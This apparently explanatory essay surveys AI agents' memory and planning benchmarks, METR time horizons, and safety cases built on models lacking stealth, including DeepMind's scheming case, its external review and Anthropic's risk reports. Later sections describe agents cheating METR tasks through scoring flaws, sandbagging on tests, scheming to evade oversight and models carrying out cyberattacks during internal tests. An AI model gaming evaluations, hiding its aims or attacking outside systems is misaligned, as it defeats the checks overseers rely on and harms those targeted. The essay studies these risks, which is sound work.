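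In one series, the agent answers 40 questions about a database with confusing labels. A column called "vrf", for example, records whether a purchase is verified, and prices are in cents for electronics but in dollars for other goods. The agent may look things up to 15 times per question, and it scores higher if it uses fewer lookups. An agent that remembers what the labels mean should soon need very few. Halfway through, the database changes, so some of what the agent has learned becomes wrong.

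A high score might only mean that the model was good to begin with. Asawa and colleagues therefore run each system twice, once with its memory and once starting afresh on every problem. They divide the improvement by the most the system could have improved:

gain = (score with memory − score without) / (maximum score − score without).

If a system scores 0.40 without memory and 0.55 with it, and the maximum is 1, its gain is 0.15 / 0.60, or 25%. The best system tested had a gain of about this size.

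| How the system remembers | Model | Gain | Cost of a run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.4% | $30.40 |
| Claude Code (history with summaries) | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23.9% | $38.60 |
| Mem0 (searched notes) | GPT-5.4 | 20.2% | $18.30 |
| Full history | GPT-5.4 | 20.1% | $18.40 |
| Full history | Claude Opus 4.7 | 19.5% | $49.60 |
| Notepad kept by the model | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18.2% | $31.50 |
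| Full history | Gemini 3 Flash | 16.4% | $7.60 |
| Codex (history with summaries) | GPT-5.4 | 14.6% | $27.20 |
| Notepad kept by the model | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 9.4% | $13.30 |
| ACE (a growing playbook of lessons) | GPT-5.4 | 8.6% | $62.80 |
| Notepad kept by the model | GPT-5.4 | 7.8% | $14.30 |
| Full history | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.2% | $15.20 |

Asawa and colleagues conclude that keeping the full history works better than special memory systems. The figures support this for ACE and for most of the notepads, but Mem0 tied with the full history on the same model. Mem0 is ahead on the leaderboard of Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench*, with a gain of 22.4% compared with 18.9% for the full history, though the scores there differ slightly from the paper's. The margins of error are several points wide, so neither result is conclusive.

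Keeping the full history also has an advantage in these series of 12 to 120 problems that it would lose in a longer job. Asawa and colleagues acknowledge that people may want to use such systems for much longer. In Froger's sessions, unedited history did harm once it approached a million tokens. The two studies are compatible if the full history is the best form of memory for a few days of work but a poor one for a year of work.

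They also split each gain into two parts. Stability is how much earlier experience helps on the first problem after conditions change, and plasticity is how much the agent gains from experience of the new conditions. If the bookkeeper moved to a new firm, the assistant would show stability by still filing invoices by month of work, and plasticity by quickly learning the new firm's account names.

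No system was best at both staying stable and adapting to new information. Sonnet 4.6 with a notepad was the most stable, but adapted less well. Systems that kept the history, including Claude Code, tended to adapt quickly. GPT-5.4 with its full history had almost no stability, so most of what it gained came from repeated practice under the same conditions. Agents often formed a wrong belief early on and kept it even when feedback showed it was wrong.

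This is the same trade-off as in the toy model, where learning the new task made the model worse at the old one. An agent that stores text can add a new note without deleting an old one, but it still has to decide which notes to trust.

How much memory helps depends on how much the work repeats. *AGENTCL* (Shu, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) compared two kinds of task series, one designed so that solutions, evidence or methods from earlier tasks would be useful later, and one without that guarantee. On the first kind, memory designs clearly differed in how well they learned. On the second kind, and on separate tasks the agents had not practised, memory often helped little and sometimes made the agents worse. The bookkeeper's invoices are much alike from month to month, so they are close to the best case for memory.

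Experience may also save time without improving the final work. In *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch*, Qin, Deng and colleagues (2026) gave five agents series of machine-learning problems, usually with 30 minutes for each. After a quarter of the time, agents scored an average of 24 points higher on a 100-point scale when they could remember earlier problems. By the deadline the average lead was 1.2 points, and only two of the five agents still did better with memory. Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol, the newest Claude and GPT models in the study, both finished slightly worse on average with memory. The researchers ran each comparison only once for most agents, so small differences at the deadline are weak evidence, but all five agents showed the early lead.

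*Continual Learning Exam* tested some of the same newer models on professional work, such as maintaining the design of a computer chip. Each of its 120 tasks has five assignments that build on one another. The best system, Claude Code with Opus 5, passed 47.67% of the assignments and completed all five in 28 tasks. The grading is strict, because an agent fails an assignment if it misses any of the requirements, which average about 27, and an agent that fails twice forfeits the rest of the task. The paper also didn't run the agents with their memory reset, so the scores don't show how many of the failures came from poor memory.

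The software around the model made a large difference. With the same six models, the agent program Hermes-Agent passed an average of 28% of the assignments, and OpenClaw passed 17%. The two programs differ in more than how they store memories, but the gap suggests that developers can still improve agents a good deal without a new model.

Training can help as well. Developers usually train agents on separate tasks, so the models get little practice at working with a long history. Froger and colleagues trained a smaller Meta model, Muse Glimmer-30B, on series of assistant tasks within long sessions, then tested it on software problems, which were not part of this training. It scored 6.0 points lower in a long session than on separate tasks, compared with a drop of 21.9 points for the same model trained on separate assistant tasks. The training changed the weights only once, before the test,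 so it isn't continual learning. But the result suggests that part of the trouble with memory comes from how developers train models, which they can change.

### Whether memory has arrived

Researchers have demonstrated all four methods, so memory has arrived in the first sense of the word. Herd listed working systems of several kinds in April 2025, less than two years after Google's keynote. So far, researchers have demonstrated learning through the weights only in prototypes and narrow tests.

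Memory has also arrived in products. Several companies sell agents that store notes, which is enough to count as memory, so Mowshowitz was right that it was coming. Google's phrase, "built to enable", was so weak that almost any model connected to a database would satisfy it.

It is much less clear that people can rely on this memory. An assistant will probably follow a single filing rule from a short list of notes, but after a year of rules, exceptions and corrections, the bookkeeper would be unwise to stop checking its work. Average scores can hide this problem. When Froger and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 the software problems in one long session, its average success hardly changed, but the share of problems it solved on all three attempts fell by 7.6 points. Even if an assistant files the landlord's invoice correctly most months, the bookkeeper still has to check every month to find the mistakes.

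There is little evidence that any system learns on the job as well as a skilled person. *Continual Learning Bench* has no human scores for comparison yet, though Snorkel AI is working on some. In late November 2026, its leaderboard had no model newer than Opus 4.7, while Snorkel AI's other leaderboards already included Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, so the newest models may learn from experience better than these results suggest. But that same month, Patel still could not use GPT-6 as a video editor.

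## How AI systems gained planning, and what is still missing

Language models have progressed further in planning than in memory. In 2023 the best models failed most small puzzles that require planning. By 2026 the best could compete with programs that specialists wrote for such puzzles, and AI agents were finishing some software projects that would take a person weeks. AI systems are still much weaker at deciding what is worth doing.

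### What a planner has to do

Researchers have long tested planning with a toy problem called Blocksworld. In it, a hand can hold one block at a time and can lift a block only if nothing is on top of it. Suppose a red block sits on a blue one and a yellow block sits on an orange one. The goal is a tower with orange on red and red on yellow.

The whole job takes ten actions if the hand starts with the obvious step of putting orange on red. Yellow is in the way, so the hand lifts yellow, puts it on the table, lifts orange and stacks it on red. These four actions achieve half of the goal, but the hand can't move red onto yellow while orange is on top of red, so it has to take orange off again.

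It is quicker to work backwards from the finished tower. Red must be on yellow before orange goes on red, which gives a plan of six actions:

1. Lift yellow off orange and put it on the table.
2. Lift red off blue and stack it on yellow.
3. Lift orange and stack it on red.

To find this plan, a planner has to track where every block will be after each action and notice when an action that helps with one part of the goal obstructs another. *Search, Fail, Recover* (2026) says that ordinary language models reliably fail with more than a few blocks because they have to do this over many dependent steps and recover from dead ends.

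### How developers added planning

The most important change was probably training by trial and reward. A developer gives the model a problem whose answer a computer can check, such as a block puzzle, and has it write out several long attempts. If two of eight attempts end in a working plan, training adjusts the weights to make the reasoning in those two more likely. Over many problems, the model picks up habits that lead to correct answers, such as checking that a block is free before lifting it. OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, was the first well-known model trained this way.

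This training needs a large supply of problems that a computer can check. *PlanningBench* (2026) describes a way to generate them automatically and tests whether practice on them helps with other planning problems. It notes that models often understand a task but produce a plan whose parts conflict, such as a timetable that books one person for two things at the same time.

Written reasoning can greatly improve a single model's results. *From Pixels to BFS* (2026) tested models on pictures of mazes. GPT-5.5 solved 15% of them with its reasoning switched off, 92% with a little reasoning and 96% with more. But Claude Opus 4.6 solved only 4% whether or not it reasoned first, so reasoning doesn't help every model with every kind of problem.

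Reasoning in advance isn't enough when the model can't predict what will happen. Suppose a shop asks an AI agent to let customers pay with gift cards on its website. The agent can use a tool to run its new code instead of predicting whether it works. A program around the model carries out each command, puts the result in the context window and has the model generate the next step. If a test shows that refunds no longer work, the agent can fix them before building on the mistake.

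Agents such as Claude Code also keep a written task list. For the gift cards, the list might begin with storing the cards' balances, accepting them at checkout and updating the tests. After the refund problem, the agent adds "return refunds to the card". The list helps the agent stay on task when error messages fill the context window or a summary replaces the earlier conversation.

For a larger job, a lead agent can divide the work among others. It might give the checkout to one agent and the refund emails to another, then combine the results. Each agent's context window holds only what that agent needs. But if the two agents use different formats for card numbers, their parts won't fit together, so the lead agent has to plan the division well.

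*End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that combines tools, revision and division of labour. Its lead agent translates a request into a formal planning language and passes it to an ordinary planning program. A checker returns any errors, and the lead agent chooses a helper to fix them, for up to four rounds. The system raised GPT-5.4's success rate on block puzzles with disguised names from 33% to 100%. Kambhampati had proposed a similar division of work between a language model and an outside checker.

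The system helped less when the model could already plan. Gemini 3 Flash solved 97% of the same puzzles with and without it. On hard instances of Sokoban, a game about pushing boxes, Gemini 2.5 Flash did worse with the system, solving 20% instead of 78%.

### PlanBench from 2022 to 2026

*PlanBench* (Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues, 2022), a test built by Kambhampati and his colleagues, provides the best record of how planning developed in AI models. It gives models eight kinds of task, such as making a plan, finding the most efficient plan and replanning after an unexpected change. The problems involve stacking blocks or delivering packages by truck and aeroplane. A program checks whether each action in the model's plan is allowed and whether the plan reaches the goal, so nobody has to judge the answers.

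The test also has versions that disguise the names but keep the rules, so "pick up" might become "attack". An ordinary planning program does equally well with the original and disguised names. If a language model does much worse with the disguised names, it was probably relying on text about blocks from its training.

Given one worked example, InstructGPT-3 made correct plans for 6.8% of the ordinary block problems and GPT-4 for 34.3%. One problem GPT-4 solved had the same starting position as the problem above but a simpler goal, putting orange on red. GPT-4 unnecessarily moved red to the table first and used six actions instead of four. PlanBench accepts any valid plan in this part of the test, so the answer counted as correct.

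*LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati, September 2024) compared these older models with an early version of o1. ("LRM" stands for large reasoning model.) The table shows how many problems each model solved without a worked example, out of 600 except where noted.

| Model | Ordinary names | Disguised names |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1 Pro | 3 | 0 of 500 |
| GPT-4 | 210 | 1 |
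| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 329 | 0 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 376 | 5 |
| o1-preview | 587 | 317 |

Google had described Gemini as "built to enable" planning. Even with a worked example, the first-generation Gemini 1 Pro solved only 68 of the ordinary problems (11%).

The new model's improvement on disguised problems is more impressive than its near-perfect score on ordinary ones. Because o1-preview might have seen the old disguises in training, Valmeekam and his co-authors also made a version with random strings for names, and the model still solved 37.3% of those problems.

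But it solved only 23.6% of 110 longer problems, which required at least 20 actions, even with ordinary names. Given 100 impossible problems, it correctly identified 27 as impossible and wrote full plans for 54. It also cost about $42 per 100 problems, compared with $1.80 for GPT-4. Fast Downward, an ordinary planning program, solved all 600 problems in each version of the main test, in about a quarter of a second each.

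Kharlapenko, Stolfo and colleagues (2026), in *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models*, studied how a smaller reasoning model, QwQ-32B, internally represents disguised words in a puzzle. As the model reasons, its representation of a word such as "attack" comes to reflect what the word does in the puzzle. When they copied representations from late in successful attempts into the early stages of new attempts, accuracy rose from about 33% to as much as 43%, so the representations were helping the model solve the problem.

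The ordinary model that QwQ was built from adapted in much the same way when it processed QwQ's reasoning. Training by reward may therefore have added fewer new mechanisms than one would expect. It works partly by making the model write enough to use an ability it already had. This ability is still uneven, since QwQ's accuracy ranged from 5% to 47% depending on the puzzle's disguise.

The original PlanBench problems, which involve at most five blocks, have since become too easy for frontier models. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) introduces 360 harder problems in eight domains, some with hundreds of blocks. A 2026 update of the paper compares language models working without tools to planning programs, including Scorpion Maidu, a winner at the 2023 International Planning Competition.

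| System | Solved with ordinary names | Solved with disguised names |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu | 234 | 234 |

Several of the models' correct plans had more than 200 actions, and one of GPT-5's had 1,729. Gemini 3.1 Pro often recognised four of the eight domains even with the names disguised, for example identifying Sokoban from the way objects moved on a grid, so memory of similar problems might have helped it there. But with the names disguised, it solved seven fewer problems in those four domains and seven fewer in the four it never recognised, which suggests that recognition doesn't explain much of its success.

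Gemini's lead over the planning programs depends on the domain and on the rules of the comparison. In Rovers, one of the eight domains, Gemini solved 16 problems and the planning program Scorpion Maidu solved 31. The planning programs were limited to 30 minutes on a single processor core, while language models run on large clusters of chips. The comparison also counted any valid plan, and older planning programs are still much better at finding the shortest one.

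These results count against the view that language models can only recall plans like those in their training text. But they don't refute Kambhampati's point about checking. Gemini 3.1 Pro still failed on almost a third of the problems, and Corrêa and colleagues used a separate program to check which of its plans were valid. When a planning program fails, it normally returns no plan, whereas a language model may return a wrong plan that looks right.

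### Planning inside the model

A model can also plan without writing anything down. In Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), researchers gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the first line of a poem, ending in "grab it". The model continued, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Internal activity representing "rabbit" was already present before the model began that line, although the researchers had expected it to choose a rhyme only when it reached the end.

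The researchers changed this activity to see whether it affected the writing. When they removed the part representing "rabbit", the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit". When they inserted "green" instead, it wrote a sensible line ending in "green", even though this no longer rhymed. Because the model changed the words leading up to the ending as well as the ending itself, it must have been writing toward the chosen word.

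Researchers have since looked for the same behaviour in models whose weights are public. *What's the plan?* (2026) reports evidence of it in 23 such models, with one billion to 32 billion weights. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, found that this planning is stronger in larger Qwen-3 models. For example, a model that has planned to write "accountant" will write "an" before it instead of "a". But even the larger models they studied seldom planned far ahead.

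A model can also contain information about a future word without using it. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) could read the coming rhyme from many models' internal activity at the end of the first line. Only Gemma-3-27B relied on that information when it wrote the second line. The others kept referring back to the word they had to rhyme with. *What's the plan?* used a different kind of intervention, which may explain why it found planning in more models.

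This evidence weakens the idea that a model can't look ahead because it writes one token at a time. It doesn't show that a model can organise a week's work, since choosing a rhyme takes place within a single line and the model never has to respond to anything unexpected.

### METR's time horizon

The evaluation group METR measures how well agents carry out longer jobs. It collects software tasks with clear criteria for success and pays skilled people to do most of them. It then takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, so a task that takes one person two hours and another eight counts as a four-hour task. AI agents attempt each task six times.

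METR fits a curve that predicts an agent's chance of success from the length of the task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% horizon as the length at which this curve crosses 50%. In simplified form, if *t* is the time a person needs, *h* is the 50% horizon and *k* sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer, then

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)ᵏ).

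Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that METR estimated the time horizons of the best public models in early 2026 at about 12 hours for 50% success and 1.5 hours for 80%. These estimates imply a *k* of about 0.67, which gives the following chances of success. The third column shows the chances if the risk of failure per hour were constant and success at 12 hours were still 50%.

| Time a skilled person needs | Chance from the curve | Chance with a constant risk of failure |
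|---|---|---|
| 6 minutes | 96% | 99% |
| 1.5 hours | 80% | 92% |
| 12 hours | 50% | 50% |
| 40 hours | 31% | 10% |

The curve falls more slowly on long tasks than LeCun's argument about independent errors implies, although METR's tasks can't measure performance at 40 hours well. One reason is that some tasks are much harder for agents than others of the same length. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. An agent that always fails at a task probably lacks something the task requires, and won't succeed just by trying again.

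Agents are usually several times faster than people at tasks they can do, so a 12-hour horizon doesn't mean that an agent works for 12 hours. It also doesn't mean that an agent can replace an employee for 12 hours, because METR compares agents with somebody new to the project, and its tasks have clearer instructions and success criteria than most real work.

*Review measuring AI ability to complete long software tasks* gives a time horizon of two seconds for GPT-2, 50 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, nearly two hours for o3 and about 12 hours for Opus 4.6. Over the whole period, the horizon doubled roughly every seven months, which is a little more than threefold a year. *METR time horizons now 10x year* estimates that recent growth has been about tenfold a year. It attributes the increase to reinforcement learning and predicts that growth will slow once this training takes up a large share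 of developers' computing power.

### Why the tasks no longer give an upper limit

METR can locate the 50% point only if it has enough tasks that the agent fails. Most of its original tasks took people eight hours or less, as METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) acknowledges. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228, and the number lasting at least eight hours from 14 to 31. That was enough for only a few months, and by May 2026 METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

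According to *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, by a member of METR's staff, Opus 4.6 could solve 14 of 19 software tasks longer than eight hours at least some of the time. With so few failures, a few tasks can change the estimate of how long a task the model can complete by many hours. METR's range for the best public models in early 2026 was 5 to 61 hours.

The estimate was sensitive to results on a few tasks even when models were weaker. *How to game the METR plot* criticises people for drawing large conclusions from only 14 tasks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded at almost 60% of tasks lasting one to two hours, but its 50% horizon was 59 minutes because it failed every task lasting two to four hours, which lowered the whole curve.

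Metavert reports that METR's reviewers rejected at least 16% of the apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours because the agent had cheated, for instance by exploiting a flaw in the scoring. Without such reviews, the horizon would partly measure how well agents can cheat.

In June 2026, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of METR's hardest tasks and could not find an upper limit of the model's abilities. The model solved some tasks that no public model had solved before. METR still thought it unlikely that Mythos 5 could fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. The model occasionally misread subtle instructions, and on a more open-ended research task it made poor choices about which measures of success to pursue and which information to prioritise.

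METR based this judgement partly on background information from Anthropic and said it would need more time and evidence to be more confident. If the horizon kept growing threefold to tenfold a year after February, the best models would have reached roughly 30 to 80 hours by December. No one has a good enough set of tasks to check this. METR now describes the abilities relevant to AI research on its website as "getting harder to measure".

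### Agents inside four companies

Public tests also miss models that developers use internally before releasing them. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and those models' full written reasoning. They also provided information about how their staff used AI.

METR found that agents were doing a significant amount of engineering at these companies. According to its *Progress Report* (2026), agents could complete software projects that would take experts days or weeks, as long as progress was easy to check. One test, MirrorCode, requires an agent to recreate a complex program in a different programming language without seeing the original code. The agent can keep comparing its version's behaviour with the original's, so it can discover its own mistakes.

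Agents did significantly worse when they needed strategic judgement or had to avoid detection or anticipate an adversary. These skills are hard to practise by trial and reward because a computer can't easily check whether a strategy was wise. A model that has to outwit someone may also get only one attempt.

The companies could withdraw without an announcement and could remove confidential details, so METR's account may omit relevant facts. METR also says it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly supported nor particularly relevant. These are reasons for some caution about the report's details, but they don't obviously explain the difference between work that is easy to check and work that isn't. The tests on Mythos 5 showed a similar weakness.

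### Work that requires judgement

In the gift-card job, the agent knows to try again when a test fails, but no test will show that a research report has missed its most interesting result. Unless an agent notices the omission on its own, it has no reason to revise its first attempt.

For Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job*, an employee of the research group picked three tasks from the group's work for AI agents to attempt. The employee expected the tasks to be relatively difficult for AI because they required things like long-term planning, creativity and taste.

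A larger test, of office work, found big gaps. According to The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work*, the testing company Artificial Analysis gave models projects that would take several weeks in an office, with the relevant facts scattered across thousands of emails, chat messages and other files. Claude Fable 5 met every criterion on only 3% of the tasks. That measure is strict, since a single omission fails an otherwise good result, but on 31 of the 91 tasks no model scored above 50%. Anthropic has since released stronger models.

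Poor memory may be part of the problem, because a person who did such work for months would get better at it. In Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026), models that repeatedly played the same complex game showed little sign of learning from it.

### Whether planning has arrived

Researchers have demonstrated planning in language models. Tree of Thoughts was an early example in 2023, and Corrêa and colleagues have since shown it on hard, newly made problems without outside tools. Google's own Gemini 1 Pro could barely stack five blocks, but less than three years after the keynote, Gemini 3.1 Pro was solving more problems than the competition winners.

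Customers can also buy products that plan, including coding agents that write and revise task lists and models that operate a computer over many steps. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model completed 72.6% of the tasks in OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, at roughly 40 minutes each. Latent Space, a newsletter for AI engineers, reports that the model scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games. Mowshowitz was therefore right that planning was coming.

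Whether people can rely on an AI system depends on how easily they can check the result. A 50% success rate is very useful for writing a program that has good tests, because the customer can discard the failures and try again. It is much less useful for booking a wedding or moving a company's records, where a mistake may be expensive and hard to undo. OpenAI's AI research intern still needed a person's help with many of its longer tasks.

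AI now plans as well as a skilled person in some domains, including many formal puzzles and some well-specified software projects. METR's findings suggest that it is weaker when the work includes choosing what to aim for or deciding which information matters. Shevlane and colleagues' definition of long-horizon planning is even more demanding, because it includes adapting to adversaries across many domains. In February and March 2026, METR found that agents were weak at anticipating adversaries, but Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have since released stronger models.

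## Whether a tested lack of ability can justify deployment

In early 2026 METR found that AI agents did much worse when they had to avoid detection or anticipate an adversary. A developer can use a weakness like this to justify deploying a model to customers or the company's own staff. The developer tests for an ability that the model would need to cause serious harm, finds that the model lacks it, and concludes that the model is safe enough to use.

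Developers may set out this reasoning in a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Engineers wrote safety cases for nuclear plants and oil platforms long before developers wrote them for language models.

### Testing what a model can do instead of what it wants

Suppose a bank wants an AI agent to pay its suppliers, but worries that the agent might divert some of the money. The developer would find it hard to show that the agent has no wish to steal, because a dishonest agent that expected a test would pay every invoice correctly during it, just as an honest one would.

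The developer could instead try to show that the agent can't steal without the bank's auditors noticing. Testers would tell the agent to try as hard as it can to steal undetected, then count how often it succeeds. If it never does, the bank has less reason to worry about whether the agent would try to steal.

Developers like this approach because nobody can reliably determine a model's goals. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that no settled methods exist for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to undermine human control. Companies publish results from alignment tests, but Cotra says it is hard to tell whether training has just taught the models to do well on those tests.

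Finding that a model can't hide its aims also makes other evidence more useful. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 10% chance that a model has harmful aims, and that a long series of tests would expose them 95% of the time if the model can't hide them. If the tests find nothing, the chance of harmful aims falls to about 0.6%. But if the model can hide its aims well enough that the tests would expose them only 20% of the time, the same result lowers the chance only to about 8%. This is why a developer would want to establish early that its model is bad at concealment.

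The inability argument still depends partly on the model's aims, because a model could do badly on a test on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. If the bank's agent aimed to steal later, it would have a reason to fail when the testers asked it to steal. The developer therefore needs evidence that the model was trying, or that it isn't skilled enough to fail on purpose without being detected.

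### DeepMind's case for Gemini 2.5 Pro

In 2025 Google DeepMind published a safety case of this kind for Gemini 2.5 Pro, in a paper by Phuong and colleagues called *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness*. It concerns scheming, in which a model secretly pursues aims that its developer did not intend. The argument has two parts:

1. To cause severe harm by scheming, a model needs both stealth at the level of the most skilled humans and at least basic situational awareness, an understanding of itself and its circumstances.
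2. Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these.

If both are true, Gemini 2.5 Pro can't cause severe harm by scheming, whatever its aims. This is a small version of the argument that a harm that requires several abilities is impossible if one is missing.

DeepMind supported the requirement for stealth by comparing the model to an employee. Ordinary oversight has stopped all but the most skilled people from sabotaging or taking over the company they work for, so an AI under similar oversight would have to be about as skilled as those people to succeed.

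For the second part, Phuong and colleagues wrote five tests of stealth and eleven of situational awareness. None of the frontier models they tested, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, showed a concerning level of either ability. DeepMind published the tests so others could run them.

Because the model needs both abilities, DeepMind could be wrong about one and still reach the right conclusion. Suppose each finding has a 20% chance of being wrong. If the errors are independent, the chance that both are wrong is 4%. But a single cause could make both wrong, such as a model that deliberately fails every test. If there is also a 10% chance of that, the chance that both findings are wrong rises to about 14%. A second missing ability therefore adds less protection than it seems to if the evidence for both comes from the same kind of test.

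### The external review

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, April 2026) assesses DeepMind's argument. Six outside reviewers each spent about a day a week on the review for three months, or roughly four person-months in total. DeepMind clarified its main claim before they began and could comment on a draft, but was otherwise little involved.

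The reviewers praised DeepMind for publishing the case and for making its reasoning unusually explicit, but found that important parts were undefined. DeepMind didn't specify what counts as severe harm, so the reviewers defined it themselves as losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties from a single incident.

DeepMind also didn't specify whether "the AI model" meant only the language model or included the tools, long-term memory and safeguards around it. This is a serious gap because saved notes alone can change how a model behaves, so a finding about Gemini without memory might not apply to the version DeepMind's staff use.

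The case covers "internal deployment", which could mean use by a few research teams or by all of Google. Google has about 185,000 employees and runs Search, Android and Gmail. A model with access to those systems could do far more damage than one that helps a few researchers write code.

The reviewers judged that the stealth tests moderately supported the claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro does not reliably show top human-level stealth on DeepMind's tasks, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacks such stealth in real use. They reached similar conclusions about situational awareness. DeepMind had not ruled out sandbagging, its tests of situational awareness were narrow, and its stealth tests overlapped more than one would expect from their number.

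The reviewers think behavioural tests alone can't give enough assurance for a deployment where mistakes could be catastrophic. Aviation and nuclear power also require evidence about how an organisation designs, checks and runs its systems.

These standards may be harsher than DeepMind intended. The reviewers set out to show that the system was unsafe, and they judged the case as the basis for a deployment decision, though they couldn't tell whether DeepMind had used it that way or had written it only as research. They also worked from published documents, so DeepMind may have had evidence they didn't see. But DeepMind would still need that evidence, and a clear definition of the system, to justify relying on the argument.

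### Severe harm without much stealth

The reviewers' most concrete objection is that people under ordinary oversight have caused enormous damage without hiding anything. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the UK alone. On 1 August 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million after it installed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the stock market in 45 minutes.

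Knight Capital's loss was below the reviewers' threshold of $1 billion, but the losses from the CrowdStrike failure were well above it. Both were accidents, so a defender of DeepMind could reply that they don't show how much stealth a deliberate saboteur would need. A saboteur would at least have to make a harmful change look harmless to whoever checked it. That takes some skill at concealment, but neither incident suggests that it takes as much as the most skilled humans have.

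The protection a weak ability gives depends partly on how many times a system must succeed. Suppose testers tell the bank's agent 300 times to divert money, and it fails every time. They can then be 95% confident that its success rate is below about 1%, because an agent with a 1% success rate would have only a 5% chance of failing 300 times in a row (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05).

If a harm required three undetected acts in a row, an agent with a 1% success rate at each would manage it once in a million tries, and the bank would almost certainly catch it first. If the harm required only one act, the agent would succeed once in a hundred tries. The bank would still probably catch it before then, but catching it after a successful act would not help if the damage was irreversible. Testers would need about 300,000 attempts without a success to rule out a success rate above one in 100,000.

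The comparison with human employees has other weaknesses. AI systems can work much faster than people and produce more than anyone has time to check. Copies of a model may make the same mistake in many places at once. People who check the work can get tired, become used to false alarms or trust the machine too much. The reviewers add that a model with no secret aims could cause severe harm just by being unreliable, a risk that DeepMind's argument about scheming doesn't address.

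### Developers are adding the missing abilities

The reviewers mainly worry that a developer will be working to add many of the abilities that its safety case relies on the AI not having. Customers want situational awareness and some of the skills that stealth depends on. The bank's agent will work better if it knows which company it works for, what its tools can do and what the auditors expect to see. An agent that negotiates contracts or tests computer security has to predict how an opponent will react.

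The reasons to expect memory and planning to arrive are therefore also reasons to expect this kind of safety case to stop working. The reviewers recommend that a safety case specify what behaviour would show it is no longer valid.

In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) try out DeepMind's safety case on an invented company that makes robots to work alongside people and wants an AI agent to write some of the robots' code. In their version, they include a separate part about overseeing the code and withdraw the original's justification for relying on oversight.

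Barrett and colleagues also discuss three timing problems. The company may respond too slowly after it detects a problem. The AI's abilities may grow during the period the safety case covers. And the robots the company has already sold will keep running code the agent wrote, even if it switches the agent off.

If a later model does well on the stealth tests, the robot company will have to drop the inability argument and rely on checking the code thoroughly, which could still work. Checking the code before shipping any robots would be much easier than recalling them later.

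### Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic publishes its reasoning in risk reports that cover several dangers. One is that a misaligned model might misuse its access to an organisation's systems, for example by altering the results of safety research. Anthropic's conclusions about this danger have become less reassuring.

*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, October 2025) judged the risk from the company's deployed models "very low, but not fully negligible". METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) agreed that the risk was low, partly because Claude Opus 4 had limited capabilities. When Anthropic introduced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it still rated the risk very low, but higher than for earlier models. It also admitted to errors and wrote that the standard of rigour those errors reflected would be insufficient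 for more capable models.

The August edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) covers Claude Mythos 5 and a slightly more capable internal model called Model 2. Its argument about misalignment begins with the claim that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to undermine the methods Anthropic uses to evaluate and oversee them.

Several later claims depend on this one. Anthropic had seen no sign of severe misalignment across a wide range of situations, and treated this as evidence that the models weren't severely misaligned. As in the calculation above, that is reasonable only if the models couldn't have hidden their misalignment. Anthropic also argued that a misaligned model would probably need several attempts to do serious damage, and that monitoring would probably catch at least one.

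Anthropic acknowledged that the models' covert capabilities might be stronger than it believed, and that relevant abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models get larger. A sudden change would be especially damaging to this argument, because Anthropic could expect to catch clumsy attempts at concealment before any model became good at it only if models improved gradually. If a new model went straight from no ability to a high level of skill, the clean record of earlier models would not help predict its behavior, and its own clean test results might only show that it was hiding successfully.

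Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that Anthropic had raised its estimate of this risk from "very low" to "low" because of recent cybersecurity incidents. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) explained that the company's models had carried out cyberattacks on outside organisations during internal tests. Anthropic did not plan to release Model 2, but its staff were already using it heavily to write software and generate training data, so keeping it from customers did not reduce the risk inside the company.

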